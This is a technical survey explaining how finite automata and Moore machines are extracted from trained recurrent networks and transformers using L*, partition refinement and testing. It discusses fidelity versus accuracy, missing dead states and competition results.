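# Extracting automata and symbolic programs from trained transformers and language models

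## Automata, transformers and learning by queries

Automaton extraction replaces a trained neural network with a small, explicit machine that behaves in nearly the same way. The simplest such machine is a finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a small number of states. Probabilistic automata attach probabilities to the states, and weighted automata attach matrices to the symbols. A separate line of work recovers short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. Researchers have studied extraction from recurrent neural networks, which also read their input symbol by symbol, since the late 1980s. Work on transformers, the architecture of present-day language models, began much later.

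A formal language is a set of strings, such as all valid email addresses or all binary strings with an odd number of ones. Researchers train a network to tell members from non-members and then test it on strings it has not seen. A perfect test score does not establish which language the network has learned, because many languages agree on any finite set of test strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction procedure then found that the network also accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @ sign. Each took a few seconds to find. Such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among their apparently perfect networks. Transformers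 can have the same problem. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a widely used score can reach 100% for a transformer that has learned the wrong language.

### Finite automata and the test languages

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states $Q$, an input alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. Given a string, the DFA starts in $q_0$, takes one transition per symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in $F$. The notation $\hat\delta(q_0, s)$ means the state it reaches after reading the string $s$. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. Several DFAs may accept the same language, but the one with the fewest states,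 called the minimal DFA, is unique apart from the names of its states.

A DFA retains only its current state from the string it has read, so if two strings lead to the same state, any continuation has the same outcome after both. The residual language of a state is the set of continuations that lead from it to acceptance, and no two states in a minimal DFA have the same residual language. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) defines a dead state as one whose residual language is empty, which means that no continuation leads to acceptance once the DFA enters it. Adriaensen and Maene call this a "garbage state". Weiss and colleagues leave such states out of their diagrams, so a diagram with two circles may represent a DFA with three states.

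A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can carry labels from any finite set, instead of just "accept" and "reject". This is useful because researchers rarely train transformers only to accept or reject strings. In one common task, the network must predict after each prefix which symbols could come next in some valid string, and whether the string could end there. With an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols, this gives $2^{|\Sigma|+1}$ possible labels. For the language $(01)^*$, which contains the empty string, `01`, `0101` and so on, a Moore machine needs only three labels to describe the task completely: in the start state, a `0` may follow or the string may end; after a `0`, only a `1` may follow; and in the dead state, no symbol may follow and the string may not end.

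The experiments in this literature reuse a small stock of regular languages, mostly over the alphabet {0, 1}. Parity contains all strings with an odd number of ones. Its DFA has just two states, yet changing any one symbol of the input flips the answer. The seven Tomita languages, which Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982, are the classic benchmark for extraction from recurrent networks:

1. strings of ones only, $1^*$
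2. repetitions of `10`, that is $(10)^*$
3. strings in which no odd run of ones has an odd run of zeros somewhere after it
4. strings that do not contain `000`
5. strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones
6. strings in which the number of zeros minus the number of ones is a multiple of three
7. strings of the form $0^*1^*0^*1^*$

None of them needs more than five states. The bounded-depth Dyck languages consist of strings of balanced brackets with a limit on nesting depth. If `0` is an opening bracket and `1` a closing bracket, depth one gives $D_1 = (01)^*$ and depth two gives $D_2 = (0(01)^*1)^*$. A DFA for depth $k$ needs a state for each nesting level from 0 to $k$, plus a dead state for strings that close a bracket too early or nest too deeply. Without the depth limit, the language is not regular, because no finite number of states suffices.

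Some of these languages are star-free, which means they are regular languages that one can build from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the repetition star. The bounded Dyck languages are star-free, even though they are usually written with stars. Parity is not star-free because it requires counting modulo two, which is difficult for transformers.

### What a transformer computes

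A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which for a formal language are the symbols, and looks up a vector for each. Attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens, so the model also needs information about their positions, either added to these vectors or built into the attention scores. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

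Attention moves information between positions. For positions $n$ and $m$ with current vectors $v_n$ and $v_m$, an attention head computes a score

$$s_{nm} = \langle A v_n,\; B v_m \rangle ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices fixed by training. A softmax turns the scores for position $n$ into positive weights that sum to one, $\alpha_{nm} = e^{s_{nm}} / \sum_k e^{s_{nk}}$, and the head returns the average of the (linearly transformed) vectors $v_m$ under those weights. A mask may hide some positions; in a language model it hides everything to the right of $n$. Theorists often replace the softmax by hard attention, which copies the vector with the highest score and ignores the rest. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, use that version, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost position.

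The feed-forward part applies the same small network to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns a vector into logits, one score per possible output, and another softmax converts these to probabilities. The possible outputs are labels such as "accept" and "reject" for a classifier, and tokens that might come next for a language model. Classifiers modelled on BERT, an early transformer for understanding text, put a special token in front of the string and compute the label from that token's final vector. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) worked with networks of this type in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*.

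A recurrent network, by contrast, keeps a hidden vector $h$ and updates it with every symbol, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. All its information about the first $t-1$ symbols must be in $h_{t-1}$, so $h_{t-1}$ serves as a state and $g$ as the transition function. On a real computer, this correspondence is exact. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network with $D$ hidden values of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states.

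A transformer has no counterpart to $g$. It processes all positions at once, and the final vector for a string depends directly on all the tokens through attention. When the string grows by one symbol, the network computes a new final vector from the whole longer string instead of updating the old one. Adriaensen and Maene therefore compare the network's forward pass with the extended function $\hat\delta(q_0, s)$, which maps a complete string to a state in one step. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and describe any state transitions in a transformer as simulated.

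A transformer's activations can nevertheless encode the state. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on three regular languages, then trained a linear classifier to recover the DFA's current state from the activations. On two of the languages, the transformers predicted the permitted next symbols perfectly and their activations separated the states cleanly. On the third, the best model reached 98.3% accuracy and its activations did not fully separate the states. An extraction method can therefore look for states inside a transformer, though it will find them less reliably than in a recurrent network, which has a state by design.

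Some transformers also cannot express certain regular languages at all. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) ranks hard-attention encoders as the least expressive, limited to what constant-depth circuits can compute, which excludes Parity. Transformers that may write out intermediate steps before answering are the most expressive, as powerful as Turing machines. Softmax attention can express Parity, but Adriaensen and Maene cite several experiments in which transformers failed to learn it from data. If an extractor applied to a transformer trained on Parity returns something other than the two-state Parity machine, its output may well describe the network correctly.

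### Fidelity and accuracy

That possibility makes it necessary to keep two measurements apart. Accuracy is agreement with the language that the network was meant to learn. Fidelity is agreement between the extracted machine and the network. Both are instances of what Zhang and colleagues call a consistency rate: for two ways $l$ and $l'$ of labelling the strings in a set $X$,

$$C(l, l') = \frac{|\{x \in X : l(x) = l'(x)\}|}{|X|} .$$

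Fidelity and accuracy differ only in whether the extracted automaton is compared with the network or with the target language. If an automaton has high fidelity and low accuracy, the extraction succeeded but the network learned the language poorly.

One of the LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained scored 100% on both its training and test sets but had not learned exactly the target language. That language contained strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order and letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds the extraction procedure proposed exactly the automaton for the target language. After another 85 seconds it found that the network accepted `aca11`, which is not in the language. By the end of the 400-second run the automaton had grown to 118 states and was much closer to what the network had learned. It agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9% of random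 strings at each length sampled.

The network and the target automaton both label every training string correctly, so these two automata cannot be distinguished using the training strings. A fidelity figure means little without the set $X$ on which it was measured. The problem is worst for languages whose members are rare. Almost no random string of letters and brackets contains correctly nested brackets, so an automaton that misses all deep nesting still agrees with the network on nearly every random string.

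### The L* algorithm

Most extraction of automata from classifiers builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 and that is not specific to neural networks. L* learns an unknown regular language by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string on which the automaton and the language disagree.

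Membership queries, like a test set, can't single out one regular language. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many regular languages fit any finite collection of answers. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in principle, since one could propose every automaton in turn, but there are far too many to try. L* uses membership queries to build a sensible candidate automaton and equivalence queries to find where it fails.

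L* keeps the answers to its queries in an observation table. Rows stand for prefixes and columns for suffixes, and the cell in row $s$ and column $e$ holds the answer for the string $s \cdot e$. The upper rows are for a set $S$ of prefixes that represent states, and the lower rows are for every one-symbol extension of a string in $S$. Two prefixes with identical rows have the same answers for every suffix tried so far, so L* provisionally treats them as the same state. For a Moore machine, the cells hold labels instead of yes or no, and Adriaensen and Maene use this version for transformers.

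Before it can read an automaton off the table, L* needs the table to have two properties. The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part; otherwise some transition would lead to a state that does not exist yet. It is consistent if any two prefixes in $S$ with equal rows still have equal rows after both are extended by the same symbol; otherwise one state would have two different successors for one symbol. The lecture notes *Learning Automata* (2024), adapted from Angluin's paper, give the repairs, and the whole procedure runs as follows:

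1. Start with the empty string $\varepsilon$ as the only member of $S$ and the only column, and fill the table by membership queries.
2. If the table is not closed, move the offending lower row into $S$ and add its extensions below.
3. If it is not consistent, find the symbol $x$ and column $e$ that expose the difference, and add $xe$ as a new column.
4. Once the table is closed and consistent, build the hypothesis. Each distinct upper row is a state, the row of $\varepsilon$ is the start state, and symbol $x$ leads from the row of $s$ to the row of $sx$. The column $\varepsilon$ shows which states accept.
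5. Ask the equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, add it and all its prefixes to $S$ and return to step 2.

L* can be traced in full on the small language $(01)^*$. It first queries the empty string, which is in the language, and `0` and `1`, which are not. The upper part of the table has only the row of $\varepsilon$, which contains "accept", while the row of `0` below it contains "reject", so the table is not closed. L* then moves `0` into $S$ and queries `00` and `01`.

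| Prefix | Part of table | Column ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | accept |
| 0 | upper | reject |
| 1 | lower | reject |
| 00 | lower | reject |
| 01 | lower | accept |

Every lower row now matches an upper row, and the two upper rows differ, so the table is closed and consistent. The hypothesis has two states, an accepting state A for $\varepsilon$ and a rejecting state B for `0`. From A, `0` leads to B, and so does `1` because it has the same row as `0`. From B, `0` leads back to B and `1` leads to A.

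This automaton correctly accepts `01` and `0101`, but it also wrongly accepts `11`, by going from A to B and back to A. It classifies every shorter string correctly. Appending `1` to `0` gives a string in the language, but no extension of `1` is in the language. A table with only the column $\varepsilon$ cannot show this difference.

Given the counterexample `11`, L* adds `1` and `11` to $S$ and queries their extensions. The rows for `0` and `1` are still equal, since both contain only "reject". But extending each by `1` gives `01`, which is in the language, and `11`, which is not. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the suffix `1`.

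| Prefix | Part of table | Column ε | Column 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | accept | reject | A |
| 0 | upper | reject | accept | B |
| 1 | upper | reject | reject | C |
| 11 | upper | reject | reject | C |
| 00 | lower | reject | reject | C |
| 01 | lower | accept | reject | A |
| 10 | lower | reject | reject | C |
| 110 | lower | reject | reject | C |
| 111 | lower | reject | reject | C |

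There are now three distinct rows. State C is the dead state, and both of its transitions return to C. From A, `0` leads to B and `1` to C; from B, `1` leads to A and `0` to C. The second equivalence query succeeds after membership queries on 14 different strings.

Implementations of L* handle counterexamples differently. Weiss and colleagues use a variant that immediately adds a suffix of the counterexample as a column. Here that suffix is `1`, which makes the row of `1` differ from every upper row, so L* promotes it and reaches the same three states with 11 strings. For parity, L* gets the first hypothesis right without a counterexample, because the column $\varepsilon$ already separates strings with an odd number of ones from the rest.

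The University of Oxford notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a short argument that L* always stops, and that it stops at the minimal DFA. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix leads to acceptance after one and not after the other, so they must reach different states in any correct DFA. The hypothesis therefore cannot have more states than the minimal DFA. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so if the minimal DFA has $m$ states, L* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries. In the notes' version, with counterexamples of length at most $n$, it needs at most $m \log n + m^2(1+|\Sigma|)$ membership queries. The same string can serve as a counterexample more than once. In the notes' example, the target language is the set of strings whose number of `b`s leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and `bbb` is a counterexample to two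 successive hypotheses before L* finds the four-state DFA.

The argument assumes that the language is regular and that every answer is correct. A network's language may not be regular. A network also tends to make scattered errors on unusual strings, and L* must add states to reproduce each error that its queries reveal.

### Equivalence queries to a neural network

One can answer a membership query by running the trained classifier on the string and reading off its decision. Equivalence queries are harder. For a recurrent network, one could in theory write out the finite automaton that its limited precision implies and compare it with the hypothesis, but with 50 hidden values of 32 bits each, that automaton could have $2^{1600}$ states.

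Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers accept the same language is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that every algorithm for the problem needs doubly exponential time on some inputs. They also constructed transformers whose shortest accepted string is doubly exponentially long in the size of the network, so searching all strings of reasonable length would suggest that such a network accepts nothing. These are worst cases built by hand, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. But tools for checking them are scarce. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) identifies only a few works that verify transformers, and the ones it names concern robustness.

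Random sampling is the obvious substitute for an equivalence query. One draws strings at random and accepts the hypothesis if it agrees with the network on all of them. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) related equivalence queries to this kind of approximate learning. A hypothesis that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of strings passes $q$ independent tests with probability $(1-\epsilon)^q$, so one that errs on a string in a thousand passes a thousand tests about 37% of the time. More draws reduce the risk of accepting a wrong hypothesis, but only relative to the distribution from which the strings are drawn.

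Weiss and colleagues instead used the hidden vectors to direct the search. Earlier extractors divided the space of hidden vectors into cells, treated each cell as a state, and followed one sample vector from each cell to find the transitions. Their weakness was that the cells had to be fixed in advance. Cutting every dimension in two, as Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles proposed in 1996, gives $2^{50}$ cells for a network with 50 hidden values. Weiss and colleagues started with one cell and split it only when L* gave them a reason to.

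Their procedure therefore approximates the network with two automata, the hypothesis from L* and a rough automaton made of cells. To answer an equivalence query, it explores both in parallel, breadth first from their initial states, and records which hypothesis states are paired with each cell. If the two automata are equivalent, each cell must correspond to exactly one hypothesis state, because the hypothesis is minimal. This correspondence can fail in two ways.

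A classification conflict occurs when the exploration reaches a string that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. The procedure returns this string to L* as a counterexample.

A partitioning conflict arises when two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis. Some suffix $s$ separates those states, so the hypothesis classifies $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$ differently, while the cell automaton must classify them the same way. One of the approximations is wrong, and running the network on $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$ shows which. If the hypothesis misclassifies either string, that string is returned to L* as a counterexample. If the hypothesis is right on both, the cell is too coarse, and the procedure splits it by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. The boundary separates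 the hidden vector of $w_2$ from those that reached the cell earlier. A decision tree stores these boundaries, and each split adds only one cell.

The $(01)^*$ example shows both how this works and how it can fail. Suppose a recurrent network has learned the language perfectly and L* proposes the faulty two-state hypothesis. At first, a single cell contains both the empty string and `0`. The network accepts the empty string and rejects `0`, as the hypothesis predicts, so the procedure splits the cell. Now suppose the new boundary leaves `0`, `1` and `00` on one side and the empty string and `01` on the other. The cell automaton then has the same two states and transitions as the hypothesis, so the query succeeds and the procedure returns a machine that wrongly accepts `11`.

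Weiss and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They made the first split aggressive, cutting the space along the ten or so dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. In the example, that would probably put `1` in a cell of its own, from which the exploration would go on to `11` and find the error. They also gave the procedure a few extra strings to check before it accepts a hypothesis. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) reports repeated extractions without these precautions from networks trained on random regular languages. Most runs then accepted the first hypothesis, and average agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%.

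With the precautions in place, the procedure recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under a second each. Across 180 networks trained on random DFAs with five or ten states, the extracted automata matched the networks perfectly in every setting where the networks had reached 100% test accuracy. Random sampling often does well on such small languages too, and it also recovered all seven Tomita languages, taking about ten seconds for each.

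The partition method outperformed random sampling on balanced brackets. The language used two brackets and 26 letters and had no limit on nesting, so no DFA could be fully correct. L* produced a series of automata, each correct to a greater nesting depth than the last. In 400 seconds, the partition method reached depth 8 on both networks tested, with 99.98% agreement on the training strings. Random sampling reached depths 2 and 3, with 87% and 94% agreement. It rarely drew nested strings, and those it did draw were padded with irrelevant letters. On one network, the partition method also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted and random sampling missed.

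The procedure checks every counterexample against the network before returning it, so each state of the extracted automaton reflects an actual difference in the network's behaviour. Accepting a hypothesis does not guarantee that it matches the network, because the hypothesis and the cell automaton can agree with each other and both be wrong. When a network has learned its language badly, the procedure tends to find errors quickly and then stall as L* revises the hypothesis to fit them. On the email network, it proposed a 134-state automaton that did barely better than chance on the training strings, then ran out of time on the next refinement.

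Later work on recurrent networks kept the framework but changed its components. For example, *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) divides the space with hyperplanes. The method can also be applied to transformers because it requires only a vector for every string and a decision computed from that vector. A transformer provides both, although it has to process the whole string again to produce the vector for each longer string.

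## Extracting state machines from transformer classifiers

Partition refinement, the method of Weiss and colleagues, needs a vector for each string that can serve as a state, but transformers by design have no state. Zhang and colleagues train a recurrent network to copy the transformer, then extract an automaton from the copy. Adriaensen and Maene instead use the transformer's own last activations as the state. Another group ignores internal vectors and looks for counterexamples by testing.

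### Extraction from a recurrent copy

Zhang and colleagues train a recurrent network to copy a trained BERT-style classifier, using two losses. The first penalizes the copy for labelling a string differently from the transformer. The second penalizes the distance between the copy's representation of a string and the transformer's final vector for it, because a copy trained only on the labels could represent strings differently from the transformer. L* can then run on the copy as on any other recurrent network.

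The extracted automata reached a fidelity of 1.0 on the languages that the transformers had learned well. On most of the languages that the transformers had not learned, fidelity was only about 0.69 to 0.76, with automata of around 30 states. Guessing would give about 0.5 if accepted and rejected strings were equally common. The low fidelity is a weakness because extraction would be most informative for badly learned languages. For a well-learned language, the researchers already have the target automaton. The copy may fail to match the transformer, or L* may fail to match the copy, and an overall fidelity score does not separate these two sources of error.

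Parity is an exception. The transformer's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, yet the extracted automaton's fidelity to it was 0.996. The automaton therefore cannot have been the two-state Parity machine, which is always right and so would have agreed with the transformer only half the time. We can infer that the transformer computed something that a finite automaton can reproduce almost perfectly on the test strings but that has no useful relation to the number of ones. A network that gives the same answer to nearly every string would produce both figures, and so would one that looks only at a few particular symbols.

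Adriaensen and Maene object that this approach explains the intermediate recurrent network instead of the transformer. The objection seems right about internal workings, because training forces the recurrent copy to process strings one symbol at a time, so it would have states whether or not the transformer has any. The objection is weaker against claims about behaviour, because an automaton that labels strings as the transformer does correctly describes those labels, however the researchers found it.

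### Extraction from the transformer's own activations

In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, the workshop version of their paper on Moore machines, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) removed the intermediate network and applied partition refinement to the activations just before the transformer's output layer. The network computes its decision from these activations with a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so one can divide the space into cells that never mix accepting and rejecting vectors. In their transformers, layer normalization gives all these vectors the same length, so they differ only in direction. When a transformer had learned its language, strings that lead to the same state of the target machine had vectors pointing in roughly the same direction.

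If a recurrent network has the same hidden vector after two strings, it must give the same outputs whenever the same symbols follow them. A transformer can give different outputs, because it reads each string again when a new symbol arrives. Two strings with almost identical final vectors can therefore belong in different states, and then no boundary between the vectors will reliably separate them. Training a network only to accept or reject does not directly push it to keep two rejecting states apart in its last layer, and Adriaensen and Maene expected such networks to be harder to analyze for that reason. Richer labels, which a Moore machine can assign to its states, separate more of them.

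Their transformers were tiny, with one layer, vectors of width 16 and four attention heads. They trained each one to label every prefix of 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, then tested it on strings of 100 symbols. They trained three transformers per language from different random starting points and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. They scored accuracy over the last ten positions of the test strings and the average correct length, which is the average number of positions before the first mistake. This length can reach 101 because the marker at the start of the string also gets a label. Both scores can measure how well the transformer matches the target language or how well the extracted machine matches the transformer.

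Whenever a transformer had learned its language, the extraction returned the correct machine. Successful runs took a fraction of a second.

The results for Parity are less reassuring, because the extraction returned exactly the two-state Parity machine in two of three runs although the transformers had not learned Parity. When the researchers trained on valid strings only, which made no difference to the outcome for Parity, the transformers labelled 47% of the late positions correctly and made their first mistake after about 15 positions on average. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 52% of the late positions. A reader who saw only the two-state diagram would wrongly conclude that the transformer had learned Parity, whereas the automaton that Zhang and colleagues extracted was faithful to a network that failed at Parity.

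The equivalence check failed to find the disagreement. Both successful runs finished in about a tenth of a second, which suggests that the check examined only very short strings, which these transformers classified correctly. The check stops pursuing a branch once it reaches a cell it has already visited with the same hypothesis state, so it can finish early when the hypothesis has two states and there are few cells. In the remaining run, the check did find a discrepancy, and L* then kept adding states until time ran out. The resulting machine was large and described the transformer only slightly better than the Parity machine did. Adriaensen and Maene attribute this to exact learning algorithms' general intolerance of noise.

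Even on easier languages, a small machine stops describing the transformer once strings become long enough. Adriaensen and Maene explain this with reset sequences, which are strings that lead the machine to the same state from any starting state. For the language of strings containing only ones, a single zero is a reset sequence because it always leads to the dead state. The transformer trained on this language attended strongly to zeros. One trained on strings that begin with a one attended to the first position. Another had to track a walker on a line of three squares, where each symbol is a step in one direction and a step off the end has no effect. Two steps in the same direction always put the walker at that end, and the transformer had separate heads for the current symbol and each of the two before it.

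This strategy depends on a few decisive symbols outweighing all the others. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one symbol in a string of length $n$ can change a softmax transformer's final activation by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the decisive symbol loses influence as the string grows. The network trained on strings of ones accepts `0111…1` once the string is long enough, because the single zero has too little influence. The walker's network fails on `0101…01`, which contains no reset sequence. Networks trained on the bounded Dyck languages $D_1$ and $D_2$ fail quickly on the same string, and in those languages only the dead state has reset sequences. The structure of the target machine thus helped the researchers find inputs on which the transformer fails, including inputs that their equivalence check did not specifically target.

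### Missing dead states

Many experiments train a network only on valid strings, much as language models learn from text. The revised version of Adriaensen and Maene's paper shows that this can change which language a transformer learns. The table compares each transformer with its target, and each extracted machine with its transformer, over the last ten positions of strings of length 100. *First* contains the strings that begin with a one, and *Ones* contains the strings made up only of ones. $G_2$ and $G_3$ are the walks on lines of two and three squares.

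| Language | Dead state in target | Transformer's accuracy | Fidelity of extracted machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 0.417 | 1.000 |
| Ones | yes | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| $D_1$ | yes | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| $D_2$ | yes | 0.000 | 0.621 |
| $G_2$ | no | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $G_3$ | no | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Parity | no | 0.471 | 0.517 |

Extraction went wrong for every language with a dead state. No training example passes through that state, so the network has no evidence about what to do there. In a language without a dead state, every string, valid or not, is the beginning of some valid string, so training on valid strings also shows the network invalid ones as prefixes.

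For First, Ones and $D_1$, the extracted machines were the target machines without the dead state. The figures for First fit this. A network that does not check for violations will label all 101 positions correctly if the string starts with a one, and will go wrong at the first symbol if it starts with a zero. If 41.7% of the test strings start with a one, the average correct length should be $0.417 \times 101 + 0.583 \times 1 \approx 42.7$, which is the value the researchers measured. The extraction had found a simple, faithful description of a network that scores badly, which an accuracy score could not have provided.

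The paper's results list the target machine for $D_1$ as recovered in two of three runs, but this is probably a mistake. The transformers were wrong on every late position, so the target machine would have disagreed with them on all of those positions, yet the extracted machines agreed with them on all of them. The paper's discussion also describes the $D_1$ machines as lacking the dead state.

The training data leave a transformer's behaviour on invalid strings open. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that transformers settle on these languages in particular because they favour functions of low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input symbol changes, as Hahn and Mark Rofin found. A machine without a dead state is less sensitive than one in which a single wrong symbol means the string is rejected whatever follows. The explanation is plausible, but Adriaensen and Maene did not test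 it.

A widely used evaluation hides the problem. In next-symbol prediction, sequence accuracy is based on an accept-or-reject decision derived from the network's predictions. The network accepts a string if it predicted that each symbol was permissible before reading it and predicts at the end that the string may stop. Its predictions after the first forbidden symbol don't affect the decision.

A two-state machine that stores only the last symbol has a sequence accuracy of 100% on $D_1 = (01)^*$, even though it makes wrong predictions after every violation. At the start and after a `1`, it predicts that a `0` may follow or the string may end. After a `0`, it predicts that only a `1` may follow. Given `0110`, it does not permit the second `1`, so the evaluation correctly counts the string as rejected. But after reading `011`, the machine still predicts that a `0` may follow or the string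 may end, although neither `011` nor any continuation of it is in $D_1$. In general, the machine for $G_n$ with suitable labels scores perfectly on $D_{n-1}$.

The workshop version shows how far the two measures can diverge. When tested on valid strings, transformers trained only on valid strings seemed to generalize well on all four star-free languages. On random strings, they predicted the permitted symbols worse than a trivial baseline that permits every symbol, or only barely better. Sequence accuracy stayed high throughout. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained only on valid strings in an influential 2020 comparison, which led them to hypothesize that transformers generalize well only on the simplest star-free languages. The extracted machines make the scores behind such comparisons harder to interpret, but they do not refute that hypothesis.

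For $D_2$, all three extraction runs hit the time limit, and the extracted machines matched their transformers on only 62% of the late positions. Leaving out the dead state apparently does not fully explain these networks' behavior.

### Extraction by testing alone

Partition refinement looks inside the network in order to find counterexamples sooner. An alternative is to treat the network as a black box and spend the effort on better tests. Membership queries work as before, and nothing in the procedure depends on the architecture. Edi Muškardin, Bernhard Aichernig and colleagues developed a method of this kind for recurrent networks, in which the current hypothesis guides the choice of test strings. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes one of the test generators, which works as follows:

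1. Reset the network and put the hypothesis in its start state.
2. With a fixed probability, choose a symbol that leaves the hypothesis in its current state. Otherwise choose one that moves it to a different state.
3. Give the symbol to both. If their outputs differ, return the string so far as a counterexample.
4. Repeat until the string reaches a set length, then start a new one. Accept the hypothesis if a set number of strings reveals no difference.

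Uniformly random strings can reach a dead state after a few symbols and stay there. This generator keeps moving between the states already in the hypothesis, so it is more likely to follow a transition that is wrong in the hypothesis.

Muškardin compared three equivalence checks on recurrent networks trained on the Tomita languages. Every network had two hidden layers of 50 units and had reached 100% accuracy on its training and test data. Each extraction had a time limit of 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton.

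| Tomita language | Partition refinement | Random sampling | Hypothesis-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds states only when the evidence requires them, so a larger automaton here means the check found more behaviour that smaller automata get wrong. For the third language, partition refinement and random sampling both stopped at the five-state target machine. Hypothesis-guided testing found a string that the network classifies differently from that machine, and the next two hypotheses had 60 and 350 states. For the seventh language, partition refinement stopped at two states, fewer than the language needs.

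These results show that the small, clean Tomita automata described the networks well on most strings, but the networks had not learned those languages exactly, and the check stopped before it reached an error. Finding the first error in the recurrent networks could take up to 7,000 test strings. The check also missed errors in the transformers trained on Parity, where the disagreement covered half of the late positions. The more faithful automaton may not always be preferable. A machine with 3,945 states is too large to read, and most of those states presumably record scattered mistakes. A five-state machine with a list of known exceptions may be more useful, as long as nobody treats it as a complete description of the network.

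The TAYSIR competition of spring 2023 asked teams to replace the same set of trained networks with simpler models. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *TAYSIR Competition* that more than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models. Half of the score depended on agreement with the network, a quarter on memory use and a quarter on computing time. Readability did not count, and any kind of model was allowed. One track had eleven classifiers and the other had ten language models, but each track included only one transformer, so the results are much more informative about recurrent networks.

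The transformer classifier was very small, with one layer of width 12 and six attention heads. It classified strings over an alphabet of 64 symbols with perfect test accuracy. The organizers had picked the smallest transformer with an error rate below 2%. The best three teams' replacements all made no errors on the test set, so their ranking depended on memory use.

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the approach that won the competition overall. It used L* and a related algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani, which adds states more gradually and so allows extraction to stop early when a network's language is not regular. For the transformer, this approach produced a DFA with two states. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes the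 runner-up, which also arrived at two states, using 129 membership queries and one equivalence query in 16 seconds.

With 64 symbols, L* has to query the empty string, the 64 one-symbol strings, and the 64 one-symbol extensions of whichever string supplied the second state. These add up to the 129 queries it made, so it apparently built its hypothesis from strings of at most two symbols. All the evidence about longer strings came from the equivalence query, for which Mayr and colleagues sampled random strings of length 22. They set the sampling so that a hypothesis that passed would, with 99% confidence, be wrong on at most 1% of strings drawn the same way, which takes about 530 strings by the usual formula.

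The two-state description of the transformer may well be complete, but agreement on the competition's test strings cannot establish that. Another network in the competition, an LSTM, also had an alphabet of 64 symbols. Mayr and colleagues again extracted a two-state automaton with 129 membership queries, and it disagreed with the network on only one of 100,000 test strings. Muškardin and colleagues extracted an 18-state automaton from the same network. It did no better on the competition's test set, and a stronger equivalence check still turned up many counterexamples to it. For a third network, an eight-state automaton made no errors on the test set, but stronger testing produced one with ten states.

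For harder classifiers, the extracted automata were either large or not useful. One recurrent network had learned a regular language with 99.8% test accuracy, so the automaton for that language would have matched the network closely, but neither of the two leading teams found it. Muškardin and colleagues extracted a DFA with 7,708 states that disagreed with the network on 7.5% of the test strings. Mayr and colleagues extracted one with about 38,400 states that disagreed on 8.4%. For a network trained to recognize enzymes from protein sequences, Mayr and colleagues found that longer extraction made the results worse, and they ended up submitting a model that rejects every string.

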